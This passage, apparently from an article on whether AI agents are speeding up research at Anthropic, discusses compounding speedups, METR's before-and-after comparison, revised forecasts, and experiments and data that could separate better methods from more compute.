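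The effect of faster research depends on whether each gain speeds up the next. Suppose the speed of research doubles each time researchers make as much progress as they used to make in two years. After the first doubling, the same amount of progress takes one year, then six months, then three. If the doublings continued without limit, the whole series would finish within two years of the first. If the speed doubled only once, Anthropic would make two years' worth of progress every year, but the pace would not rise further.

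METR's comparison cannot distinguish these two cases, because it has only one rate before October 2025 and one after. To see compounding, researchers would need to find that the new rate is itself rising, which could take some time with only a few models a year. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, described earlier, put the average strength of the loop below the level at which it would sustain itself. That estimate predates Anthropic's latest internal models.

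Both people who expected slow progress and people who expected fast progress have had to revise their expectations. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes widely on AI forecasts, had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Naam estimates that task lengths at OpenAI and Google are less than a hundredth of what *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario, had projected.

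### Data that would separate better spending from more spending

A company could learn a good deal by training four models, using last year's and this year's methods, each with last year's and this year's amount of compute. Suppose they received these scores:

| | Last year's compute | This year's compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last year's methods | 100 | 106 |
| This year's methods | 110 | 118 |

Last year's best model scored 100 and this year's scored 118. Extra compute accounts for 6 to 8 of the 18 points, and better methods for the other 10 to 12. Training the two extra models needed to estimate this split would be expensive at full size, but smaller versions would give a rough answer.

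This comparison still leaves out the resources the company used to find the better methods. If it ran twice as many experiments as the year before, its researchers and agents may have used each GPU-hour no better than they did then. To find out, the company would need monthly records of the compute used for experiments, the tokens used by agents, and the improvement each project produced. The records should also show how many experiments changed a decision and how many only repeated an earlier run, as some did in InnovationEval.

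Records alone cannot show what would have happened without agents. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Their experiment could also vary how much help the teams get from agents. If teams with agents made more progress on the same compute, the agents would be using it better. If they made more progress only when they also had more compute, the number of chips would be the main limit.

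Anthropic already has part of this information. The data METR examined included past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, and the company's spending on running agents over time. Anthropic could publish some of it as ratios, such as the improvement per GPU-hour compared with a year earlier, without describing the methods behind the improvement. McCandlish said in November that the company planned to release its own analysis of its research speed.
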